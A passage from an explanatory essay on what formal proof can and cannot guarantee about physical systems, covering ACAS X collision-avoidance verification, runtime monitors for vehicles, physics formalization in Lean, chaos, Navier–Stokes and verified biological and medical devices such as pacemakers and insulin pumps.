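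The solver dReal avoids undecidability in another way, by allowing a small error δ that the user chooses. When checking whether a collision is possible, it returns either "no", which is reliable, or "yes, if the numbers in the problem may change by up to δ". If the size of each quantity is limited, it can always reach one of these answers, even for formulas with sines and exponentials. In the worst case, the car's rule stops it exactly at the obstacle, so dReal may report a collision that would need an extra millimetre of travel. If an engineer adds a metre of margin to the rule, dReal should return "no". Real cars don't stop to the millimetre, so a design that fails this test probably needs the extra metre.

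### Collision avoidance in the air

Engineers have also applied these methods to an industrial system not designed with verification in mind. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration to succeed the current one, TCAS. It advises pilots to climb, descend, or refrain from either, but never to turn. It is meant to keep other aircraft out of a puck-shaped zone around the plane that extends 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet above and below.

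ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores, which a computer produced by weighing the risk of a near collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table is too large to put into a hybrid system and prove things about. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore first proved, without using the table, in which situations each piece of advice is safe. They then checked whether the table gives each piece of advice only in those situations.

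Suppose a pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. To comply, the pilot must at least accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the plane reaches that rate, and then hold it. This minimum response traces a curve followed by a straight line, and a pilot who climbs harder will be above that path. Another aircraft is therefore safe if it always stays below or to the side of every puck centred on the path. The team proved in KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X, that if every piece of advice meets this condition, no other aircraft ever enters the puck.

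They needed two versions of the condition. One refers to every future moment, which makes the proof easier. The other uses only the current positions and speeds, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. They proved that the two are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this theorem as a case study in reusing proofs. Once somebody has proved the system safe with the first version, its safety with the second follows easily.

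The theorem assumes that both aircraft fly in straight lines as seen from above, that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the sensors are perfect. It also assumes that the pilot follows the advice, normally within 5 seconds. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice, a situation this theorem would not cover.

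In the second half of the work, the team checked the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but other advice would have met it. Assuming pilots reacted after 3 seconds, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The remaining 97.7% included points where no available advice met the condition, so not all of them were safe.

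In one counterexample, the plane is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would pass through the same altitude long before they met horizontally. But the table's advice is not to climb, so the plane levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other aircraft passes within 67 feet vertically, almost directly above or below it. The team traced the fault mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the two would meet, and the developers set about improving it.

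The 2.3% is not the chance that ACAS X gives bad advice in flight, because grid points are not equally likely to occur and the designers placed them closer together where the danger is greater. Many of the counterexamples were also harmless, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. The follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), accounts for this by checking whether any later advice could still prevent a near collision. This reduced the number of counterexamples from tens of billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots reacted and how hard they might accelerate.

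In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending 1,500 feet apart, with the other aircraft 300 feet above the pilot's. The table advises the pilot to keep descending, though advice to climb would have worked. The pilot's plane is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest advice to descend is for only 2,500, which is too little to get clear.

The team shared such cases with the ACAS X developers as stress tests. The developers had already found one of the strange behaviours through simulation. But simulation alone could not have shown that the advice was safe at billions of points for every permitted pilot response.

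Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison with the table a thorough test, not a verification. In flight, an aircraft is almost always between grid points, where ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points. The blend can favour advice that is not the best choice at any of them. The theorem is about the safe regions, and nobody had proved that the whole table stays within them. Other researchers later compressed such tables into neural networks to save memory (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019, *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*). These networks require a different kind of verification.

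The theorem also assumed that the other aircraft could not manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It identified conditions under which a pilot can always avoid a collision, even if the other pilot is confused and makes the worst possible choices. There are still limits on how hard the other aircraft can climb or dive, and the pilot's own plane must be able to outmanoeuvre it within those limits, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The new theorem shows that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that the ACAS X table would recommend it.

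### Checking the model while the machine runs

Jeannin and colleagues suggested building the proved regions into ACAS X, so that the system could check its advice against them in flight and replace any unsafe advice. This would be a *runtime monitor*, which checks during operation that observations still fit the assumptions of the proof.

A method called ModelPlex derives such monitors from the proof. As Platzer points out, proving a model safe doesn't make a car safer if the model doesn't describe the car, so ModelPlex uses measurements to test the fit. At each step, the monitor checks whether the model allows the change from the last set of readings to the current one. The formula for this check has its own proof that the safety theorem holds for the real machine as long as the readings pass.

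One kind of monitor sits between the controller and the motors. If the car's controller tries to accelerate without enough room, the monitor brakes instead. The controller can then be an unverified neural network, since the monitor overrides its unsafe commands. A second kind compares the machine's motion with the model's equations. Platzer's example is a ball that, in the model, bounces without losing speed. A real ball would set off the monitor at its first bounce, because it comes up more slowly than it went down.

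On the wet road, the second kind of monitor works correctly, but the car still crashes. The driver starts braking at 20.2 metres per second, 40.8 metres from the obstacle. A tenth of a second later, the speed should be 19.7 but is 19.9, so the monitor raises the alarm. By then the car is 38.8 metres from the obstacle and needs 66 metres to stop. The only sensible response is to brake, which it is already doing. The monitor could not have detected the low grip from the car's speed any earlier, because the grip did not affect the speed noticeably until the car braked.

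Measurement error makes detection slower. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems with uncertain sensors. If each speed reading may be off by 0.25 metres per second, error alone can make two readings differ by 0.5, so a gap of 0.2 is not evidence of a wet road. A monitor that only compares neighbouring readings may therefore miss the problem. Detection is certain only when the monitor compares readings more than half a second apart, and the car travels another 10 metres in that time.

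A monitor is therefore most useful when a safe response is still available after the alarm. A slow warehouse robot can respond by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do. For a car, engineers could add a sensor that detects rain or measures grip, so the monitor can act before the car is too close to stop. They would then have to justify another assumption about the world, that the sensor's reading predicts how well the car can brake.

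### Landing on Mars

Most machines in use have, at best, a proof for one component. As NASA's Perseverance rover descended into Jezero Crater in February 2021, its landing system compared camera images with a map to locate itself and avoid dangerous ground. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the digital design for this navigation in simulation and with a model checker.

This gave them much stronger evidence that the logic had no design errors of the kinds they had specified, which was worthwhile because nobody can repair a chip during the descent. The proof did not cover the accuracy of the map, dust in front of the camera, a faulty transistor, the heat shield or the parachute. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed, for many different reasons, and a perfect chip would prevent only some of those failures. The successful landing does not show that the rest of the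 mission was provably safe, or how much the checker contributed.

### Other road users

Nobody sells a car with a proof that it will not crash. The equations for braking are simple, and wet roads are manageable because engineers can measure grip. People are much harder to model. Platzer's logic can leave another driver's choices open so that the proof covers them all, but nothing can be proved without some limits on those choices.

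Suppose the car is following another and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. If the car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, it takes at least 25 metres to stop. The car behind needs 42.8 metres in the worst case, so a gap of 17.8 metres is enough. But if the car in front runs into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, so that gap is far too short. To cover that case, every car would have to keep nearly 43 metres back. In heavy traffic, another driver would then pull into the space, and the car would be too close again through no fault of its own.

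Safety is harder to guarantee for pedestrians. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, reacts in a tenth of a second and doesn't speed up must stay below 24 km/h to be sure of stopping for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. That limit may be reasonable beside a row of parked vans, but applying it on every street with a pavement would slow traffic greatly. The alternative is to assume that pedestrians don't step out so suddenly, but then the theorem doesn't apply when one does.

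Aircraft fly farther apart than cars drive, and fewer of them are involved in any one encounter. The proof for a manoeuvring aircraft still needed a limit on what the other pilot could do. A car in a city may have to deal with dozens of people at once, who also respond to what it does. It has to recognise them first, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in a camera image.

Researchers were still examining these assumptions in 2026. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a researcher at the University of York, considers vehicles whose AI systems learn to predict their surroundings. Such a system may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but this correlation may not tell engineers whether a particular car is still safe when visibility drops or a sensor degrades. Zou argues that a vehicle must keep checking whether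 the conditions under which it was validated still hold, and work out what to do when they don't. This is harder because the simulator, planner and runtime monitor in a vehicle's safety case may each rest on different assumptions about acceptable risk. Zou doesn't test this argument with measurements, but the wet road example supports it.

Ammann's programme also aims at systems that combine physical motion, chance and neural networks. According to its May 2026 plans, this will require new theory and tools, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The plans also include run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence in case the mathematical model does not match the sensor readings.

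Engineers have used KeYmaera X on ACAS X, railway systems and ground robots that avoid obstacles. Trains are easier to prove things about than cars, even though they are heavy and slow to stop, partly because people have spent nearly two centuries controlling what can get onto the track. Fences keep pedestrians off the line and signals keep other trains out of the section ahead, so a proof can more safely assume that the track is clear.

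## What does it mean to prove something in physics or chemistry?

An engineer who proves that a car will stop takes the equations of motion for granted and measures the tires' grip on the road. Physicists and chemists often want to know whether the equations are right, so they need to distinguish three claims: that a theorem follows from the equations, that a computed solution is within a known distance of the exact one, and that the equations describe a real substance. Proof can establish the first two, but only measurement can establish the third.

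Newton's law of cooling describes how a cup of coffee cools with the equation *T*′ = −*k*(*T* − *R*), where *T* is the temperature of the coffee, *R* is the temperature of the room and *k* is a constant. We can prove from this equation that coffee that starts warmer than the room never gets colder than the room. A computer can also bound the temperature at a given time. If the coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C and *k* is 0.05 per minute, it is between 62.4 and 62.5 °C after ten minutes. But a real cup also loses heat by evaporation, which the equation leaves out. In dry air, a thermometer could show that an open cup has ended up slightly colder than the room, so the theorem doesn't apply to that cup.

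### Writing down a chemist's assumptions

Irving Langmuir's theory of adsorption, which is about gas molecules sticking to a surface, shows what a proof assistant adds to a textbook derivation. Suppose the surface has *S* empty sites and *A* occupied ones. At pressure *P*, molecules land at the rate *k*₁*PS* and leave at the rate *k*₂*A*. At equilibrium the two rates are equal. Writing *K* for *k*₁/*k*₂, the occupied fraction of the surface is:

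> *A*/(*S* + *A*) = *KP*/(1 + *KP*)

A chemist would accept this after two lines of algebra, but Lean also requires the conditions that *S* and *k*₂ are not zero, because the algebra divides by both. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, working in Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, formalized this theory and its extension to many layers of molecules, known as BET theory, in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022). They had to add mathematical conditions missing from the original derivations.

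Some of these conditions are bookkeeping, but others have a physical meaning. BET theory adds up a series of the form 1 + *x* + *x*² + …, which has a finite sum only if *x* is less than 1. The value of *x* increases with pressure and reaches 1 at the pressure where the gas condenses into a liquid. Above that pressure the layers would grow without limit, so the formula no longer applies.

Lean does not test Langmuir's physical assumptions that all the sites are alike, that each holds one molecule, and that neighbouring molecules don't affect each other. Real surfaces have cracks and impurities. A chemist can test the theory by measuring how much gas sticks at several pressures. If half the sites are full at 1 bar, three quarters should be full at 3 bar. A result of 60% would count against the theory even if the algebra were correct. Measuring 75% would support the theory but not prove it,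 since a different mechanism might produce the same curve.

Josephson's group has since worked on chemical reactors that run at a constant temperature, and *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) extends the approach to electrical circuits.

### A false theorem about Higgs fields

Physlib, formerly PhysLean, is the largest physics library in Lean. Its contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do when they write a paper, and derive what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from a few axioms. Someone else can later derive the starting point from something more fundamental.

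*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes what was meant to be a routine exercise for this library. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field of a kind called a doublet, and a popular extension adds a second. The *potential* assigns an energy to every combination of values of the two fields, and it is stable if that energy never falls below some fixed value. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006), a standard reference, gives a simple test for stability. Tooby-Smith chose this paper because its argument was mathematical and probably correct.

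One can write the potential as *V* = *K J*₂(*k*) + *K*² *J*₄(*k*), where *K* is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields and *k* is a "direction" given by three numbers. According to the 2006 paper, the potential is stable exactly when the following holds in every direction:

> *J*₄ > 0, or else *J*₄ = 0 and *J*₂ ≥ 0.

When *J*₄ is positive, the squared term eventually outweighs the other one, so the energy has a lowest value in that direction. But this lowest value may decrease without limit as the direction changes.

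Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens, with *J*₂ = *k*₂ and *J*₄ = (1 − *k*₁)². It passes the test in every direction. Where *J*₂ is negative and *J*₄ positive, the lowest energy in a given direction is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄). If *k*₁ = cos *s* and *k*₂ = −sin *s* for a small angle *s*, this is roughly −1/*s*², which is −100 for *s* = 0.1 and −10,000 for *s* = 0.01. At *s* = 0, both terms vanish and the energy is zero, so checking that direction alone doesn't reveal the problem. Tooby-Smith's corrected test requires a single lower limit that works for all directions.

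He believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. It probably affects few later results, because it concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many authors use just the *J*₄ part, which is unaffected. He worries about how many other physics papers would fail the same scrutiny. He had picked this one as unlikely to contain a mistake, so the result is more troubling than if he had gone looking for one, though a single paper can't establish an error rate.

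Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively, and people wrote and checked all the Lean statements, so there is good reason to think the statements mean what a physicist would expect. Finding out whether nature contains a second Higgs doublet requires experiments at particle colliders.

### Computing with guaranteed bounds

Formalizing the derivations in a physics paper doesn't check the computed numbers that physicists mostly rely on. *Transmission representation of the Josephson free energy beyond the short-junction limit* (2026), a paper on superconducting junctions, comes with about 33,000 lines of Lean. Its author began the formalization in August by asking an AI agent to attempt it. The figures and the comparisons with simulations still rely on ordinary Python code.

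A computer normally keeps about 16 digits of each number and rounds off the rest. *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact answer is certain to lie within the bounds. To three decimal places, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334], and three times that is [0.999, 1.002], which contains the exact answer, 1.

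The bounds can become uselessly wide. If *x* is in [1, 2], interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* in [−1, 1], because it treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated. *Affine arithmetic* reduces this problem by recording which errors have a common source.

Solving a differential equation adds another source of error, because the computer works in steps and has to account for everything that happens within each step. An example is *x*′ = *x*, with *x* = 1 at the start and a step of length 0.1.

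- Guess that *x* stays in [1, 1.2] during the step. Its rate of change is then at most 1.2, so it rises by at most 0.12 and cannot leave the guessed interval. This confirms the guess and narrows it to [1, 1.12].
- A straight-line estimate gives 1.1 at the end of the step. The curve adds *h*²/2 times a second derivative, where *h* is the step length. That derivative is also in [1, 1.12], so the correction is between 0.005 and 0.0056.

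The exact value is therefore between 1.105 and 1.1056 (it is 1.10517…). A solver repeats this thousands of times, starting each step from the previous step's bounds.

Most scientific computing comes with a weaker guarantee. For a large class of linear equations, the Lax equivalence theorem states that if a method is stable and properly approximates the equation, its results approach the exact solution as the grid gets finer. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) gives a machine-checked proof. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the error on a particular grid.

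### The Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations, a drastic simplification of how a fluid moves when heated from below:

> *x*′ = 10(*y* − *x*)
>
> *y*′ = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*
>
> *z*′ = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

On a computer, solutions of the Lorenz equations trace a shape like a butterfly's wings and never seem to repeat. For decades nobody could rule out that the exact solutions eventually settle into a regular cycle hidden by rounding errors. Stephen Smale made this question number 14 on his list of mathematical problems for the twenty-first century.

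Warwick Tucker proved in *A rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th problem* (2002) that the Lorenz equations have a chaotic attractor. He took a horizontal plane that solutions cross, covered the relevant part with small rectangles, and had a computer follow each rectangle with interval arithmetic until it crossed the plane again. Every rectangle came back inside the covered region, so solutions that start there keep returning to it. He also bounded how much the motion stretches distances between neighbouring points. The proof combined these results with earlier theory. Solutions that pass very close to the origin can take arbitrarily long to return, so there he replaced the step-by-step computation with formulas worked out by hand.

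The proof depended on Tucker's program being correct. Fabian Immler later wrote a solver for differential equations, proved in Isabelle that its bounds are correct, and used it to recheck Tucker's computations, though not his whole argument. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) describes how Immler's method uses affine arithmetic to enclose every state the system can reach. Mathematicians have used computer-assisted proofs on other chaotic systems, and *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a case study of an orbit that joins two resting points.

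### What chaos costs

In the Lorenz system, small errors grow on average by a factor of e^0.906 per unit of time, according to numerical estimates. An initial error of one millionth therefore reaches size 1 after *t* units, where:

> 10⁻⁶ × e^(0.906 *t*) = 1, so *t* = ln(10⁶)/0.906 ≈ 15.2

A measurement ten times as accurate adds ln(10)/0.906, or about 2.5 units. To forecast 100 units ahead, one would have to know the starting point to about 39 decimal places. (The formula holds only while the error is small compared with the attractor, which is a few dozen units across.)

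This rules out long exact forecasts, even with perfect equations and a verified solver. The solver's bounds would be correct, but they would soon grow to cover the whole attractor. Tucker's proof avoids this by following each rectangle only until its next crossing, then using an invariant to extend the result to all later crossings.

Chaos leaves room for proofs about where the system can be. Let *V* = *x*² + *y*² + (*z* − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). From the Lorenz equations:

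> *V*′ = −20*x*² − 2*y*² − (16/3)*z*² + (608/3)*z*

The squared terms dominate far from the origin, and a little algebra shows that *V*′ is negative everywhere at a distance of 39.3 or more from (0, 0, 38). A solution that starts within that distance therefore stays within it forever, even though nobody can say where it will be after 1,000 units. A limit of this kind is enough for many purposes, such as showing that a pressure stays below what a vessel can withstand.

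### A question no algorithm can settle

Some questions in physics have no general method of proof. The *spectral gap* of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. It affects how the material behaves near absolute zero. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) showed in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can take a description of how neighbouring particles on a grid interact and always determine whether there is a gap.

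Their method resembles the one for hybrid systems. They designed interactions whose lowest-energy state encodes the history of a computation. Whether a gap exists then depends on whether the computation ever stops, which no algorithm can always determine.

The result applies to an infinite grid. A finite piece of material has a finite list of energies, which a computer can in principle calculate to any accuracy, though the time required grows enormously with the number of particles. Physicists use the infinite grid because it usually approximates a large sample well. For the specially designed interactions, it may be a very bad approximation, because a gap could appear or vanish only beyond some enormous size that nobody can compute in advance. These interactions are also highly artificial, with a huge number of possible states for each particle. It is still possible to prove that a particular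 material model has a gap, and physicists have done this for some simple ones.

### Navier–Stokes and real fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

> ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth, or that they can break down. Two of the four ways to win the prize require proving a breakdown, and these allow a smooth outside force.

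On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a breakdown of this kind, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, and a Lean version took another 17 hours. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) restate the theorem in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region, that sets a still fluid in motion so that its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its total energy stays bounded.

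The flow is a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster. The construction starts with the flow and defines the force as whatever is left over in the equation. The hard part is making terms that become infinitely large cancel so precisely that the remainder is smooth. Constantin and colleagues, who did not verify the construction, proved that in a flow of this shape the force cannot vanish near the singular point. It can't be analytic there either, so no power series can describe it.

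Real water would not follow the equations that far. In the construction, the core's radius shrinks in proportion to the square root of the time left, and its speed grows slightly faster than one over that square root. Suppose, for illustration, that the core is 1 centimetre wide and spins at 1 metre per second one second before the end. With about half a millionth of a second left, it would reach the speed of sound in water, roughly 1,500 metres per second, while still 7 micrometres wide. Water compresses noticeably at such speeds, so the assumption of constant density fails well before the core is as small as a molecule. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, the equations also assume that fluids can be divided indefinitely, but real fluids consist of molecules.

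A proof of the opposite result would not have shown that water obeys the equations either, only that they never break down under a smooth force. Because they can break down, no theorem can establish that every flow stays smooth, so anyone who wants guaranteed bounds on a computed flow has to prove that this particular flow does. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the result does not cover flow along a solid surface, such as a wing or the inside of a pipe.

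Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and its own review as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's prize rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), Lei and Ren call the work a major advance and rewrite half of the proof in a more readable form. They rewrite the rest in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). Two specialists were able to do this, which is good evidence that the written argument is sound. But *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), from November, still uses the phrase "if its result is true",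 and Bastounis and colleagues dispute that the Lean proof matches the written one.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge claimed a proof that the fluid equations can break down with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, a key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released, so nobody else could fully check it. Even if the proof holds, the equations would stop describing real water before the speed became infinite.

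Engineers who work with fluids expect little to change. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac quotes Florian Schaefer of New York University as saying that the equations have a "regime of validity" within which they describe the physics well enough. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specializing in turbulence, estimates that a new aircraft can take ten years and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of that time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests, which he blames on the software. For an airliner, the equations are probably good enough, and the harder task is to compute their solutions accurately. Guaranteed error bounds would help if anyone could make them tight enough for turbulent air around a whole wing.

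## Can anything be proved about living systems?

Biologists can prove properties of simplified models of a few genes, and engineers can prove properties of molecules they have designed or of the program in a pacemaker. But unlike for fluids, nobody has written down the equations for a living cell, and biologists have never measured many of the numbers that would go into those equations.

### Two genes that switch each other off

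A gene is "on" when the cell is making the protein it encodes. Some proteins attach to the DNA near other genes and switch those genes on or off, so genes form a network. The simplest mathematical model of this network is a *Boolean network*. Every gene in it is either on or off, and a rule determines each gene's next state from the current states of the others.

Suppose genes X and Y switch each other off, so that each is on at the next step exactly when the other is off now. If both update at the same time, the network has four states:

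| X and Y now | X and Y next |
|---|---|
| on, off | on, off |
| off, on | off, on |
| off, off | on, on |
| on, on | off, off |

The top two states never change. Biologists often interpret such a state as a cell type, because a liver cell and a skin cell carry the same DNA but keep different genes on. In temporal logic, the claim that a cell with X on and Y off stays that way is:

> (X and not Y) → G(X and not Y)

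A model checker would confirm this, as anyone can by reading the table. With 30 genes the table would have over a billion rows.

The checker would reject the claim that every cell eventually settles into one of the two types. Its counterexample would be a cell that starts with both genes off, turns both on, turns both off again, and repeats this cycle forever. But real genes don't switch in perfect unison. If the model instead changes only one gene at a time, the claim becomes true, because whichever gene comes on first keeps the other off.

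A more detailed model uses the amounts of the two proteins, *u* and *v*:

> *u*′ = *a*/(1 + *v*²) − *u*
>
> *v*′ = *a*/(1 + *u*²) − *v*

The fraction is the rate at which the cell makes each protein, which falls as the other protein builds up. The last term is the rate at which the protein breaks down. If *a* is 4, the cell can settle with 3.73 of one protein and 0.27 of the other, either way round, as the Boolean network predicts. If *a* is below 2, the only resting point has equal amounts of both, so the cell can't use them to store a memory. The Boolean proof therefore applies only to cells that make enough protein.

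Gardner, Cantor and Collins built this network in bacteria and described it in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli* (2000). A pulse of a chemical or of heat flipped the cells from one state to the other, and they stayed there after the pulse ended. But a cell may contain only a few copies of a protein, so chance can also flip the switch. A model that counts individual molecules and gives each reaction a probability can bound how often this happens but can't rule it out.

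### Predictions from larger networks

*Predictive Modeling of Signaling Crosstalk during C. elegans Vulval Development* (Fisher, Piterman and colleagues, 2007) applies model checking to six cells in a developing worm. Each cell takes on one of three roles, depending on a signal from outside the group and on signals between neighbours. The team checked what would happen if some cells ran ahead of others. Most mutant worms in the model still had a fixed pattern of roles, but a few could end up with different patterns. The analysis suggested that the pattern is stable only if the outside signal acts before the signals between neighbours. In the laboratory, the team then found this delay between the signals in normal worms, but it was missing in mutants with unstable patterns.

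Researchers can also start from the experiments and search for networks that fit them. *Defining an essential transcription factor program for naïve pluripotency* (Dunn, Martello and colleagues, 2014) did this for mouse embryonic stem cells, which can either renew themselves or turn into other kinds of cell. The simplest network that explained all the earlier results had 12 components, three inputs and 16 interactions. The team used this approach to predict how the cells would respond when several genes were disturbed at once, and 70% of the predictions were correct.

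That is a good result for such a small network, since some of the responses were far from obvious. But the networks had already passed every earlier test, so their failure on the other 30% means that something was missing from them.

### Circuits made of DNA

DNA circuits are easier to specify because people design them. A short strand of DNA can push another strand off its partner, and the released strand can set off the next reaction. A design is therefore a list of permitted reactions, which is already a system model.

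Consider one reaction, A + B → C, which starts with *a* molecules of A, *b* of B and none of C. Each reaction uses up one A and one B and makes one C. Two quantities therefore never change:

> A + C = *a*, and B + C = *b*

The reaction stops when A or B runs out, and the number of C molecules then equals the smaller of *a* and *b*. This is true regardless of the order in which the molecules meet, so the circuit provably computes a minimum.

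In a test tube, some molecules release their output without the right input, which chemists call *leak*. With 1,000 molecules of A and none of B, the answer should be zero, but if 1% of the A molecules leak, it is 10. The proof covers only the listed reactions, which don't include leak.

Designers also have to worry about molecules reacting with the wrong partner. In *Design and analysis of DNA strand displacement devices using probabilistic model checking*, Lakin, Parker and colleagues (2012) checked small components for such interference and found design flaws that designers could fix on paper. They then used the components in a circuit that determines which of two kinds of molecule is more common. Such exhaustive checking works only for small populations of molecules, and a test tube contains billions.

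### Pacemakers and the hearts they control

A dual-chamber pacemaker senses beats in the heart's upper and lower chambers and stimulates either one if its beat is late. Its program consists mostly of timers that all run at the same rate, so it belongs to the class of machines for which an algorithm can always decide whether they are safe.

Jiang, Pajic and colleagues (2012) verified a pacemaker design in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, using descriptions from the manufacturer Boston Scientific. They combined the design with a heart model that could beat at any moment within set limits, so the proof covered many hearts. The pacemaker and heart need to be checked together because a pacemaker can work exactly as programmed and still turn a healthy rhythm into a dangerous one.

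Suppose the pacemaker stimulates the lower chambers 150 milliseconds after each beat of the upper ones. In some patients the electrical signal then travels backwards and reaches the upper chambers 250 milliseconds later. The pacemaker detects this as a new beat and stimulates the lower chambers again. Each round takes 400 milliseconds, so the heart races at 150 beats a minute even though the patient is lying down.

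Pacemakers can prevent this by ignoring the upper chambers for a while after each lower beat. If they ignore them for 300 milliseconds, one can prove that the loop never starts in a patient whose backward signal takes 250 milliseconds. If the signal takes 350 milliseconds, the loop still runs, at 120 beats a minute. Ignoring the upper chambers for longer would protect that patient too, but it would also lower the fastest natural rhythm the pacemaker can follow. The 300-millisecond setting already limits that rhythm to about 133 beats a minute, because the pacemaker can't respond to a new upper beat for 450 milliseconds of each cycle. An active patient may need a faster rhythm.

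The guarantee therefore depends on how slowly signals travel backwards in the patient's heart. A doctor can measure this and adjust the pacemaker, but it may change later. The timing model also assumes that each pulse makes the muscle contract, an assumption that fails if a wire slips out of place.

### Insulin pumps

An automatic insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and decides how much insulin to give. Too much can kill within hours, and the pump can't take it back. Suppose each unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by *s*, and *I* units from earlier doses have yet to act. If the glucose reading is *G*, a safe rule would allow a new dose *u* only if:

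> *G* − *s*(*I* + *u*) ≥ 70

Doctors usually count a glucose level below 70 milligrams per decilitre as low. If only insulin lowers glucose and the sensor is accurate, this rule provably keeps the patient at 70 or above. At a reading of 180, with *s* = 40 and no earlier insulin still active, it allows 2.75 units.

But *s* varies between people, and within one person it changes with exercise, illness and the time of day. If it is really 60, those 2.75 units lower the glucose by 165, to a life-threatening 15. A designer who assumes 60 for everybody would allow only 1.83 units. That protects the sensitive patient, but it lowers the glucose of someone with *s* = 20 only from 180 to 143, and persistently high blood sugar causes damage over the years. As with the car on a wet road, someone has to decide which cases the guarantee should cover.

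More realistic models use differential equations for how the body absorbs food and insulin. In *SMT-based Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017) treated meals as random and used a solver to design controllers with a guaranteed bound on the probability of unsafe glucose levels. The bound is guaranteed only if the patient eats roughly as modeled and the equations describe the patient's body.

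Developers usually test controllers on simulated patients instead. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator with 300 virtual patients as a substitute for animal trials. Even if 300 patients drawn at random all do well, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate 300 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The virtual patients also share the same equations and differ only in their parameters, so if the equations omit some effect of stress or illness, it is missing for all 300.

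### Simulating a whole cell

Pacemaker and insulin models describe one organ or one substance. The most complete models of a living thing describe JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that scientists reduced to 493 genes. Even this cell has parts that nobody fully understands. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, an early attempt at modelling it, classed 91 of its 452 protein-coding genes as having "unclear functions". A review, *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, reports that later work assigned a function to all 452, partly by comparing the genes with those of other species and predicting the shapes of their proteins.

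In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) simulated 20 minutes of the cell's life in three dimensions. They took the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, the machines that make proteins, from microscope images. They also simulated a full cell cycle, but without tracking where the molecules were.

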